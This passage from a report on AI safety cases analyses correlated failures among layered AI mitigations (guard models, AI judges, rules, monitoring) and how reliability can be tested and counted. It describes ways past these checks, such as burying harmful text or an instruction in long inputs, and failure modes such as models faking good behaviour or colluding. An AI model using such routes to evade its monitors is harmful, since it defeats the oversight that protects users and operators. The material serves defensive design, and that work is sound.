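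The seven mitigations form 21 pairs. Six pairs include the guard model, which blocked almost everything, and their correlations were between 0.01 and 0.11. The other 15 correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but only five exceeded the reference level of 0.62, by at most 0.026. The three comparisons behind that reference level differed from each other by up to 0.094, so an excess of 0.026 is little evidence of strong coupling.

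This means the experiment cannot show that any particular pair of mitigations causes the agreement. The mitigations are still not independent, since a correlation of 0.6 is far from zero. Much of the agreement seems to come from the requests. After the researchers allowed for how easily the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation of the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

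### The same message, and the whole stack

To measure how often mitigations miss the same attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every mitigation on the same 800 attack messages. One text filter and one probe blocked none of the messages, which gave the pair a correlation of exactly 1, a value that would normally mean total dependence. Four of the seven mitigations let through at least 770 of the 800 messages unchanged, so their correlations with each other mostly show that they were doing nothing. The researchers therefore recommend including the unprotected model in every such test.

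A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 messages, but the attack succeeded almost as often with the probe as without it, because most of the blocked messages would have failed anyway. A safety case that reports how many attacks a mitigation blocked should also report how many of those would have caused harm without it.

For stack failure, they compared two numbers. The predicted rate is the share of harmful requests on which every mitigation had failed when attacked separately. The measured rate comes from attacking the assembled stack:

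| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best single mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six mitigations without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Vicuna, all seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama-2, six mitigations without the guard | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

Both stacks without the guard did significantly worse than predicted. The prediction already allowed for overlap in the requests on which the mitigations failed, so a developer who knew that overlap would still have overestimated how well these stacks would work. For all seven mitigations on Vicuna, the difference from the prediction was too small to be meaningful. None of the four two-mitigation stacks tested did better than its stronger member alone.

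Stacking also made the system refuse more harmless requests than expected. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven mitigations when each was tested alone. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no mitigation had refused alone. Each mitigation the retailer adds may turn away real customers, and testing each one alone would understate how many.

### Why strong mitigations cannot be assessed this way

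The correlation between two mitigations' failures is undefined if either one never fails. If one fails on only two or three requests in 100, a single different result can change the correlation greatly. Alotaibi and Ahmed had this problem with the guard model. When they compared its results across three runs on Vicuna, the correlations were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.31.

The comparison was inconclusive on Llama-2, where the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests even with no mitigation. The three correlations between unprotected runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. With only two runs, the researchers would have had a single baseline of 0.50 and would have concluded that no pair's correlation exceeded it. With the third run, they could see that the baseline was too unstable to support that conclusion.

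The method therefore works best on mitigations that are too weak to rely on. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe measuring effective safeguards as an open problem. For the retailer, a low measured correlation may only show that one mitigation rarely failed during the test.

A mitigation can also look strong because it was tested against an attack it handles well. The guard model let through 3% of attempts under the first attack method, but 19% under a second method that tried about a thirtieth as many candidate messages. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measurement applies only to the combination of stack, attacker and protected model that was tested. Their study is also limited to single exchanges with small, old models, and it relied on an automated grader to decide which answers were harmful. The grader's verdict changed 4.7% of the time when it graded the same answer twice.

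### When 67 models are all wrong

Studies of ordinary tasks can include many more models, because mathematics answers are easy to check. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%). Any system that picks one of the models' answers, for example by majority vote, must also get those 17 wrong.

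If the AI models' errors were independent, all 67 would almost never be wrong together. Chen used a stricter baseline than independence, testing whether the correlations between pairs of AI models could explain the 17 problems that every one of them got wrong. He fitted three statistical models to those correlations, and they predicted that all the AI models would fail on 2.1% to 2.6% of problems, about half the observed rate. The simplest statistical model was accurate for a pool of two AI models, but it increasingly underestimated how often they all failed as the pool grew.

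Even exact pairwise correlations cannot establish that three or more mitigations fail independently. Suppose that three of the retailer's mitigations each fail on 100 of 1,000 attempts, and that every pair fails together on exactly 10, as independence predicts. With these same pairwise results, all three could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 10 attempts. Independence predicts 1.

Chen's figures depend on small counts. The 95% interval for the all-wrong rate on the math problems is 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few mistakes in the answer key would noticeably change the comparison. An earlier version of the analysis used the wrong type of correlation, which made the observed rate look 32 times too high. Eighteen models all failed the same 5 of 63 programming problems, again more than their correlations predicted.

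The format of the questions also made a large difference. When the models could choose from a list of answers, at least one of them got each of 79 graduate-level science questions right. When Chen removed the options, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. With dozens of models choosing from a short list, one may well be right by luck. An AI judge also chooses from a short list of verdicts, but a stack with two or three judges has far fewer chances of a lucky guess.

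### Programs written by different models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI in place of human programmers. It gave the original missile-launch specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the original test of 200 cases.

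Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of one million further cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs written by different agents in different languages failed on the same inputs. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Another group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

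As in the human experiment, redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million cases on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. The experiment used only one specification and one program per combination, so the exact numbers could change in a repeat.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed on the same tests significantly more often than they would by chance. The share was 71.8% for tests of unusual or extreme inputs.

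They then measured how much this coupling reduces the benefit of voting. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five did so 91% of the time. That improvement was only 44% of what independent failures would have achieved, and the share was 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the style of instruction hardly helped, which suggests that the retailer would gain little by using one model with two different prompts as its two judges.

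Nogueira and colleagues kept only problems of medium difficulty and discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed basic tests, so their rates don't describe AI-written code in general. They also treated every test of the same type as equally hard. Some of the coupling they found may therefore come from tests that any programmer would find difficult.

### Why task errors are indirect evidence

These three studies show that different AI models often make the same mistakes, which is a reason to suspect that AI mitigations also make the same mistakes. The retailer cannot infer from these studies how often its own mitigations will fail together.

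One reason is that the models in these studies all did the same job. In a stack, the agent's training has to keep it from proposing bad actions, while the judge has to recognise bad actions the agent proposes. A model might be poor at the first and good at the second. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which related models write, defend and test software. Ghanem expects them to share blind spots but says nobody has directly measured this across all three roles. The paper also treats independence as a property of a pair, so a judge that fails independently of one agent may share many failures with another.

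The demands also differ, because a contest problem has a correct answer and does not change in response to the model, whereas an attacker can look for messages that a particular stack handles badly. The researchers also choose the problems, which affects how often models fail together. Joint failures would be rare if most problems were easy and common if most were so hard that nearly every model failed on them.

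### Which pairs came close to independence?

The main results of the five studies can be set side by side, although they use different comparisons:

| Study | What failed together | Observed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Fixed rules and an AI judge | 1.3% of dangerous actions | 1.4% if independent |
| Yang | Two AI judges | 5.2% of dangerous actions | 1.1% if independent |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Pairs of mitigations on Vicuna, without the guard | correlation of 0.49 to 0.65 | 0.62 with no mitigation |
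| Chen | All of 67 models | 5.2% of mathematics problems | 2.1% to 2.6% from pairwise correlations |
| Ron and colleagues | At least two of 48 programs | 429 in a million cases | 115 if independent |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Votes of five programs | 44% of the possible gain | 100% if independent |

Only the pairs that combined fixed rules with an AI judge came close to independence. The guard model's correlations were also low, but it failed too rarely for them to mean much. Choosing models from different companies helped with the programming problems, where voting among programs from several models captured more of the possible gain than voting among programs from one model. It made little or no difference for Yang's judges.

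Yang notes that his pairs of judges had correlations similar to those in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. This similarity is weaker support than it seems, because the two sets of correlations measure different things. Yang gave every judge the same actions and measured whether judges missed the same ones, whereas the correlations he cites measure shared vulnerability, with a different message for each mitigation.

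The encouraging result applies to two of the retailer's four mitigations, the fixed rules and the AI judge. None of these studies measured whether an agent's trained restraint and a judge of its actions fail together, and none included people who respond to alerts. If the alerts come from an AI model, the monitoring may behave like another judge.

Suppose the retailer's training, judge and monitoring are coupled as strongly as Yang's three Claude judges, so that together they give as much protection as 1.46 independent layers, and that its rules are independent of them. If each mitigation fails on 10% of attempts, all four would fail together on roughly 35 in 10,000, compared with one in 10,000 if all were independent. The retailer has no evidence for or against coupling this strong.

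### Why the cause remains unknown

At least two things could explain why AI judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Or the judges may share a weakness that comes from how developers made them. Ghanem lists several things that models can have in common, including training data, an ancestor model, safety training and the tools around them. A judge trained on other data might help if the cause is shared training data. But if the actions are hard for every model, the retailer needs a mitigation that checks something else, such as how many records leave the database.

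Yang tried to separate the explanations by estimating how hard each action was from the number of other layers that missed it. When he used the other two judges for this estimate, difficulty explained 62% of the excess joint failures on the strict count and 54% on the lenient count. When he added the rules, the figures fell to 48% and 32%. The result therefore depended on which layers were used to estimate difficulty, and the data did not show which choice was right. Yang also checked whether disguised wording was a possible shared weakness that makes two judges fail together. Pairs of judges missed actions with such wording less often than plainly worded ones.

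The share that Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to difficulty also varied, from 71% on Vicuna to 34% on Llama-2, and was 48% on Vicuna under the second attack method. The remainder may not come from the mitigations, because the choice of harmful requests and the automated grader could also produce agreement.

The programming studies got further because people can read a program and find the mistake, whereas no line of code explains an AI judge's verdict. Ron and colleagues could point to the wrong circle. Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying error.

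Alotaibi and Ahmed expected correlation because all of their mitigations surround the same model. Testing this requires changing only the model and keeping the mitigations the same. If the shared model is responsible, better safety training should make the mitigations less correlated. The average correlation was lower on Llama-2 (0.29) than on Vicuna (0.59). But the correlation between runs with no mitigation was also lower on Llama-2 (0.30, compared with 0.62), so the difference is not evidence that the mitigations were more independent there.

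## How can an independence requirement be written and checked?

A developer can write an independence requirement without knowing why AI judges fail together. Nuclear engineers also have limited evidence, because common-cause failures are rare. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an international effort to pool records of these failures. But inspectors can check what the safety systems have in common before any of them fail.

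### What nuclear inspectors look for

ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors, lists four types of dependency:

- Functional dependencies come from shared services, such as one power supply or one cooling-water system.
- Spatial dependencies come from a shared location, where one fire or leak can reach both systems.
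- Inherent dependencies come from a shared principle of operation, such as two pumps of the same design that break under the same overload.
- Human dependencies come from shared people or processes, such as one designer or one maintenance team making the same mistake on both systems.

Operators reduce spatial dependencies with distance or fire barriers, and functional ones with separate supplies. They address inherent dependencies with diversity, meaning different ways to do the same job. For example, a reactor can be shut down with control rods or with water that contains boron. Assigning different maintenance teams to different systems makes it less likely that one mistake affects them all.

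Some dependencies are harder to find. Two brands of pump may contain a part from the same subcontractor, so ONR expects operators to check sub-suppliers where that is reasonably practicable. Cables from separated systems may meet in one control room. The accident itself may also disable safety equipment. ONR gives the example of Fukushima in 2011, where a single event disrupted all the safety systems even though they were diverse and separated.

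Inspectors can miss a dependency, so ONR also limits the reliability that operators may claim. The best claim for a single system is typically between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100,000, however much redundancy it has. ONR generally wants at least two diverse systems for faults expected more than once in 1,000 years. The 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that common-cause failure limits overall reliability regardless of the number of redundant trains. The guide notes that the same principles apply to major chemical hazards, where layer of protection analysis already requires each layer to be independent.

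A diversity rule can be easy to check and still be too weak. According to the National Academies, the NRC presumed in its 1996 guidelines that two digital systems were diverse enough if they differed in programming language, hardware, function, signal and design team. But the NRC also accepted "nameplate" diversity, meaning two systems with the same function from different vendors. An AI judge from a different company than the agent's model would pass that test, even though Yang found that judges from different companies often missed the same actions. The IAEA reports that countries have not agreed on how much diversity is adequate for backup systems that trigger a reactor's safety equipment.

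Machine builders use a points system instead. The checklist in Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* awards up to 100 points for measures against common-cause failure, including 25 for immunity to electromagnetic interference and 5 for staff training. AI developers lack the failure records they would need to copy this system.

### What can AI mitigations share?

AI mitigations can share at least eight things. In the retailer's case, each could cause a joint failure, and an assessor could check for each:

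| What they share | How it could cause a joint failure | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | One phrasing misleads both the agent and a judge built on the same model | The model version recorded for every call |
| Training data | Models from two companies both saw little text in some language | Joint failure rates in that language |
| Vendor | One faulty update changes the judge and the alerting model overnight | Contracts, subcontractors and update logs |
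| Prompt | The judge's instructions and the fixed rules come from one list with a gap | Who wrote each, and from what |
| Evidence seen | The judge and the staff trust the same false database entry | The original source of every input |
| Infrastructure and credentials | One stolen administrator account can switch off the judge and the rules | Access records, and drills with one service down |
| Human reviewers | One tired person approves exceptions to the rules and reads the alerts | Rotas and approval records |
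| Management pressure | Before a holiday sale, a manager has staff loosen both the judge and the alerts | Who can change thresholds, and who did |

In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov give similar advice on machine-learning components in self-driving cars. They recommend varying the development tools, model designs, training data and teams. They also warn developers not to assume independence and advise them to use measured correlations where possible.

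Designers can remove some of these dependencies. For example, a standard for nuclear control systems, summarised in iTeh Standards' *EN 62340:2010* (2010), calls for avoiding communication paths that could spread a failure between channels. The retailer could apply this by never showing its judge the agent's explanation of an action, since the explanation of an agent that has been tricked might mislead the judge too.

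### Reviewers who read the same source

Reviewers with different models, vendors and prompts will still fail together if they all rely on the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) calls a group of reviewers that one upstream fault can reach an "epistemic fault domain". In one of its examples, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A faulty monitoring service reports that nobody is using the copy, and every reviewer that relies on that report may approve the deletion. A network log or the database's own status page would show that the copy is in use.

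He and Yu measure reviewers' exposure to shared faults with a "cut", the smallest number of upstream faults that can reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve and one outdated data feed reaches three of the five, the cut is one. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers cannot raise the cut if the number of approvals required stays the same. Replacing reviewers that share a source, or requiring more approvals, can raise it.

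The cut depends on which faults the analyst considers. Two reviewers who use separate interfaces appear to have a cut of two if the analyst overlooks that both interfaces query the same database. Discovering another shared source can lower the cut but never raise it, so He and Yu treat unknown dependencies as shared.

In one simulation, two of three reviewers had to approve an action. When three different models read the same corrupted source, they approved 96.8% of unsafe actions, almost the same as three copies of one model (97.3%). When three copies of one model read separate sources, only one of which was corrupted, they approved 6.7%. When all three reviewers had to approve, the rate was 72.7% for different models sharing the corrupted source and 0.1% for copies of one model with separate sources.

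These figures illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence about real models. He and Yu set the probability that a simulated reviewer would believe a corrupted source, and they excluded faults shared by copies of a model from this comparison. Given these choices, separate sources were bound to do better than separate models. They also published 120 tasks for testing the idea on real models but did not report results on them.

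The retailer has this problem too. Its judge, fixed rules and monitoring staff all rely on the same company directory to decide whether a recipient, such as the courier firm, may receive customer data. If someone adds a false entry, all three may let a transfer through. That one fault breaches the two-of-four criterion because only the agent's training still works. A mass leak would require a second fault, because the training keeps the agent from exporting records in bulk to any recipient.

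### Long inputs weaken many guard models

A single condition can also weaken all the mitigations at once. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful texts inside harmless Wikipedia text and tested 13 guard models, two of them at two settings. As the total length grew from about 250 to about 32,000 words, the share of harmful texts that the models caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, with falls ranging from 15 to 86 points. The models recognised harmless texts almost as well as before.

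Chen and colleagues tested whether length alone was responsible by also filling the long inputs with copies of the harmful text. The average catch rate then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. The main problem was therefore that the harmful part became a small share of the input. Checking long inputs piece by piece improved the average results of six guard models by 22%.

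The study was not designed to measure joint failures, but its figures give a minimum rate for them. Two of the models, Qwen3Guard-Gen on its strict setting and YuFeng-XGuard, missed 12% and 17% of the harmful texts at the shortest length. If they failed independently, both would miss about 2% of the texts. At the greatest length they missed 67% and 68%, so both must have missed at least 34% of the same texts, whatever the correlation between their failures.

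An attacker could exploit this by burying one instruction in a long email thread to the retailer. The judge and any model that raises alerts both read the thread, but a rule that counts records leaving the database doesn't. If the retailer tested its mitigations only on short messages, it would not find this weakness.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Developers can also look for shared weaknesses before they have any test results. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, did this for seven techniques meant to make AI systems behave safely:

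- **Human feedback** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **AI feedback** replaces some or all of those ratings with another model's.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a strong model under a weaker supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AIs argue in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** changes the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks among AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.
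- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They then listed seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. For each technique, they used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether each condition applied. Their table gives this picture:

| Failure mode | Techniques affected | Techniques not affected |
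|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | 2 (debate unclear) | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 (Scientist AI unclear) | Representation engineering, amplification |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | 4 | Debate, Scientist AI, amplification |
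| AI systems collude | 3 (Scientist AI unclear) | Human feedback, representation engineering, amplification |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, amplification |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, amplification |
| The model generalises dangerously from its safety training | 6 | Scientist AI |

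The techniques that are easiest to add to current models share the most failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical ratings, so adding one to the other covers no new failure mode. Human feedback has the same ratings, except that it is not vulnerable to collusion. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though it is uncertain whether debate works in practice.

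The ratings are judgements, and the paper is inconsistent about some of them. Its table rates iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but its text says it may be prone to both. The text also lists sudden capability growth as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks that rating as unclear. The table and the detailed analysis say representation engineering is vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, while the closing discussion says it isn't. Debate and representation engineering share one failure mode if the table is right, and none if the closing discussion is right.

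Even a consistent table would not give a joint failure rate, because a shared failure mode means only that two techniques could fail under the same condition. The table would not show how often the condition occurs or whether both would fail on the same demand. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and it covers only training and design. At the retailer, it therefore applies to the agent's trained scope-keeping but not to the rules or the monitoring. The retailer can still use the method by including in its joint tests every condition that affects two of its mitigations.

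### A requirement for the retailer's agent

The retailer can now replace "the mitigations are independent" with conditions that an assessor can check:

> (1) The safety case must list everything that mitigations share, and an assessor from outside the project must check the list against designs, contracts and access records. (2) Mitigations count as one if a single fault in a shared service, account, data source or staff team could make them fail on the same attempt. If the retailer cannot tell whether they share one of these, it assumes they do. (3) Mitigations that share a model, training data, a vendor or a prompt also count as one unless they pass a joint test. The test must give 95% confidence that the share of attempts on which they fail together is no more than twice what independence predicts, or one in 1,000, whichever is higher. (4) A mitigation does not count for an initiating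 event that can disable it. (5) At least two mitigations, counted this way, must hold on every attempt. Tests must give 95% confidence that no more than one attempt in 1,000 breaches this condition.

The second and third conditions cover different problems. A test with a correct directory does not show what happens when the directory is wrong, so good test results do not make a shared data source acceptable. Blind spots that come from training data have to be found by testing, because they are not visible in the design.

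The third condition has a precedent in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), which describes a system where several AI models review changes to computer infrastructure. Without better evidence, the system treats the failures of reviewers from one model family as highly, possibly perfectly, correlated. The limit of twice the independent rate is a choice, but it separates the pairs that Yang measured. His rules and judge failed together at less than half the limit, while two judges failed together at more than double it.

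Suppose the retailer's list has four entries:

| Shared item | Mitigations that share it | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Directory of approved recipients | Judge, rules, monitoring | Count as one, because a false entry could mislead all three |
| Base model | Judge, monitoring (the model that raises alerts) | Count as one, because they failed the joint test |
| Administrator account | Judge, rules, monitoring | None, after the retailer created separate accounts |
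| Public training text | Training, judge, monitoring | None between the training and the other two, because they passed the joint test |

The retailer's four mitigations count as two: the training, and a group made up of the judge, the rules and the monitoring. With little effort, the retailer can raise the count to three by giving the rules their own short list of recipients, maintained by a different team, so that they no longer depend on the directory. To reach four, it would also have to run the alerts on a model that passes the joint test with the judge, and give staff another way to check recipients.

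The count makes a large difference to the safety case. The figures below assume that the counted mitigations fail independently and that a group is only as good as its best member:

| Counted mitigations | Chance of a breach if each fails on 10% of attempts | Highest failure rate each can have to stay within one breach in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.05% |

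The agent's training doesn't count as a mitigation for actions that start with the agent. If the total is three mitigations, excluding training leaves two, and both must hold. If the total is two, only one is left, so the retailer cannot meet the criterion.

The 24-hour restoration time also changes. With a count of three, losing the rules leaves two and no spare, so the retailer would have to suspend the agent immediately.

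The rule is deliberately strict. If the judge shares one item with the rules and a different one with the monitoring, all three count as one, even though disabling them all would take two faults. Using the cut would give more credit here, but only if the retailer is confident that it has found every shared item.

### Objections to adding layers

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that people recommend defence in depth too readily. One objection is that a small team may achieve more by concentrating on one layer, and that some layers give much better value than others. Diversity can also slow a system down. In He and Yu's test of their own review system, a diverse panel cut approvals of unsafe changes from 18.5% with a single reviewer to 0.3%, but added a typical delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. If the retailer used such a panel for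 all 20,000 of its daily tool calls, customers would wait a combined 8 to 23 extra hours a day.

The retailer can limit this cost by using the panel only for actions that could expose many records. The counting rule also helps it decide where to spend money, because a separate list of recipients would raise the count from two to three, while another judge that reads the same directory would leave it at two.

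Extra layers also add complexity. OscarD points out that more components can interact in more ways, which gives attackers more to exploit and makes a mistake in the safety case more likely. For example, ONR notes that adding pressure-relief valves increases the risk that one opens when it shouldn't. Bloomfield and his co-authors describe trials of a miniature self-driving car in which one model decided whether the car was on a straight or a corner, then passed control to a specialised model. The first model sometimes selected the wrong specialised model, although early results were still significantly better than with a single model. A new layer should therefore have to improve the results of the whole stack, counting any legitimate work it blocks. Simple layers have an advantage, since people can inspect a rule that counts records much more easily than another AI judge.

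Another objection is that a mitigation that differs from the others may still add very little if it is weak. OscarD argues that a sufficiently capable attacker can get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. Against such an attacker, it may be better to build one very strong layer.

Against ordinary attempts, though, an unrelated check that misses half of them prevents as many leaks as a second judge as closely coupled to the first as Yang's judges were. A check that misses 95% would prevent only one leak in 20, however independent it was. The retailer should therefore set a minimum standard for each mitigation, for example that it works on at least 80% of each type of attempt. Another commenter, zeshen, similarly argues that engineers add barriers because even good ones fail, and that this doesn't justify building weak ones.

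Finally, layers may make people complacent. OscarD worries that AI safety researchers will build many small defences because the main problem, giving very capable systems the right goals, seems too hard. Similarly, the retailer's team that trains the agent might relax because it expects the sandbox to catch mistakes, while the staff who read alerts might assume that the judge has already stopped anything serious.

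The two-of-four criterion is a partial answer, since it reveals weakened mitigations before any data leaks. The counting rule removes the incentive to add layers for show, because a layer that shares a critical dependency with an existing one does not raise the count. But neither rule helps if managers treat a breach without a leak as a success and don't repair the failed mitigations.

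## Can AI mitigations be specified and tested to the same standard?

The retailer's requirement depends on tests that give 95% confidence of no more than one breach in 1,000 attempts. Older industries set similar targets for equipment such as pressure relief valves. When the pressure in a vessel gets too high, the valve lets gas out before the vessel bursts. The retailer's AI judge, a kind of classifier, should likewise stop out-of-scope actions before any records leave the company.

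### A relief valve and an AI judge

The valve must open at a specified pressure and let through a specified amount of gas each minute. Two inspectors with the right gauges will agree on whether it did. The judge must reject any action that copies or sends the records of customers the agent is not currently serving. A bulk export clearly counts, but it is less clear whether an action counts when a woman asks when her husband's parcel will arrive, or when a courier needs the addresses for tomorrow's deliveries. If two trained employees label 500 proposed actions and disagree about 10, the retailer cannot show that the judge fails less than once in 1,000, because its staff disagree on 2% of actions about what counts as a failure. Yang's two ways of counting a referral to a reviewer showed how much such disagreements can matter.

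Safety requirements are hard to state in aviation too. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to check its systems properly against their safety requirements. It traces failures to flaws in the requirements themselves. For example, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

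Valves and judges also fail for different reasons. A valve can fail because its spring corrodes or dirt makes the valve stick. Such faults usually appear at different times in different valves, so a second valve helps, and records of old valves help predict how new ones will perform. Software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that its faults are there from the start. An exact copy of the judge has the same blind spots as the original. The judge can also give different answers to the same input, which adds randomness unrelated to wear.

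Engineers who choose a valve can list the events that might raise the pressure and test the valve under more stress than it will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that such testing works only if the system responds smoothly to an identifiable stress. Software usually doesn't, because it fails on particular combinations of events. A judge that rejects an export of 5,000 records may accept the same export when the request is in Welsh or inside a table. Nobody can list all such variations in advance, and attackers look for them.

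Finally, a valve that has passed its test changes only through wear, but the judge can change overnight if its supplier updates the model, and the retailer may not notice. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad software fix can do unlimited damage to reliability. They see only one way to gain confidence in a fix, which is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by that fix. The retailer would therefore have to repeat its tests after every update.

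### Conventional software already strains the standard

Most of these problems existed before AI. IEC 61508, which defines the safety integrity levels, highly recommends statistical testing of software at the highest level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. The standard lists good development practices for each level, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found little hard evidence that these practices work, and no agreement among the standard's users about what reliability a developer can claim after following them.

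Requirements have nevertheless become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, had to fail on no more than one demand in ten million. Twenty years later, the limit for a proposed British reactor was one in a billion. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that expensive analyses supporting claims of such reliability often turn out to be wrong. An AI developer may therefore be falling short of a standard that older industries do not always meet either.

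Conventional engineers do have one big advantage in that they can examine the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) quantify this advantage in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is about even. If engineers have studied the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same 1,000 hours make it likely that the system will run for another 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, so a developer testing an AI judge can't get this added confidence.

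Some of the mitigations around an AI system are ordinary engineering and qualify for the bonus. For network isolation, "the sandbox can connect to these three addresses and no others" is an exact requirement, and a technician can check it by reading the settings and trying to connect to a fourth address. The retailer's limit of 30 customer records a minute is just as easy to state and check. Ordinary engineering can still go wrong, as it did in September 2026 when a misconfiguration let an OpenAI model reach the internet. A rule can also work exactly as written and still not cover the hazard, as happened with Yang's original rules on cloud services.

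### How many tests without a failure?

If a mitigation fails on a share p of attempts, the chance that it gets through n independent attempts without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a developer needs enough attempts that a mitigation with a failure rate of p would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

The retailer faces about 11 real attempts a day, so the requirements work out as follows:

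| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts without a failure | Time to collect them from real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 3 days |
| 0.01 | 299 | 4 weeks |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 9 months |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 7 years |

The usual rule of thumb is 300 attempts to test a limit of 0.01 and 30,000 for 0.0001. The retailer's limit of one breach in 1,000 needs about 3,000 attempts, three times as many as it sees in a 90-day deployment window, so it has to create most of its test attempts itself.

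The retailer can still support the claim if a breach occurs during the test, but it needs more attempts, about 4,700 with one breach and about 6,300 with two. It should decide before it starts how many attempts to run, since otherwise it could keep testing until it got the result it wanted by luck. If it repairs the fault behind a breach, the repaired stack is a new system and the count restarts from zero.

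To pass reliably, a stack needs a breach rate far below the limit. A rate of one in 10,000 attempts is a tenth of the limit, but a stack with that rate would still breach its criterion at least once in 3,000 attempts about a quarter of the time.

Published test collections for AI models are mostly too small for limits this strict. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight of them. Seven had at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, was too small to rule out a rate of 0.1%. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 prompts. A developer whose model produces no harmful outputs in 520 prompts can still report, with 95% confidence, a harm rate of at most one in 174.

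Littlewood and Strigini offer a more direct way to read such a result. If we start with no knowledge of a system and it survives t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The formula works much the same way for attempts as for hours. After 3,000 attempts without a breach, the retailer has a 3,000/4,000 = 75% chance of no breach in the next 1,000, which is one deployment window. For a 95% chance, it would need 19,000 attempts without a breach.

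Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's record with earlier products reduces the testing a new one needs by less than people expect. If we knew nothing about a development method beforehand and it has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or five in six after four good models.

Testing can't show that the most demanding systems are reliable enough. Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer whose maximum allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Engineers would expect to run one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure. Fixing faults along the way doesn't help much, because the faults that cause errors often show up first and the rest cause errors only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each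 caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

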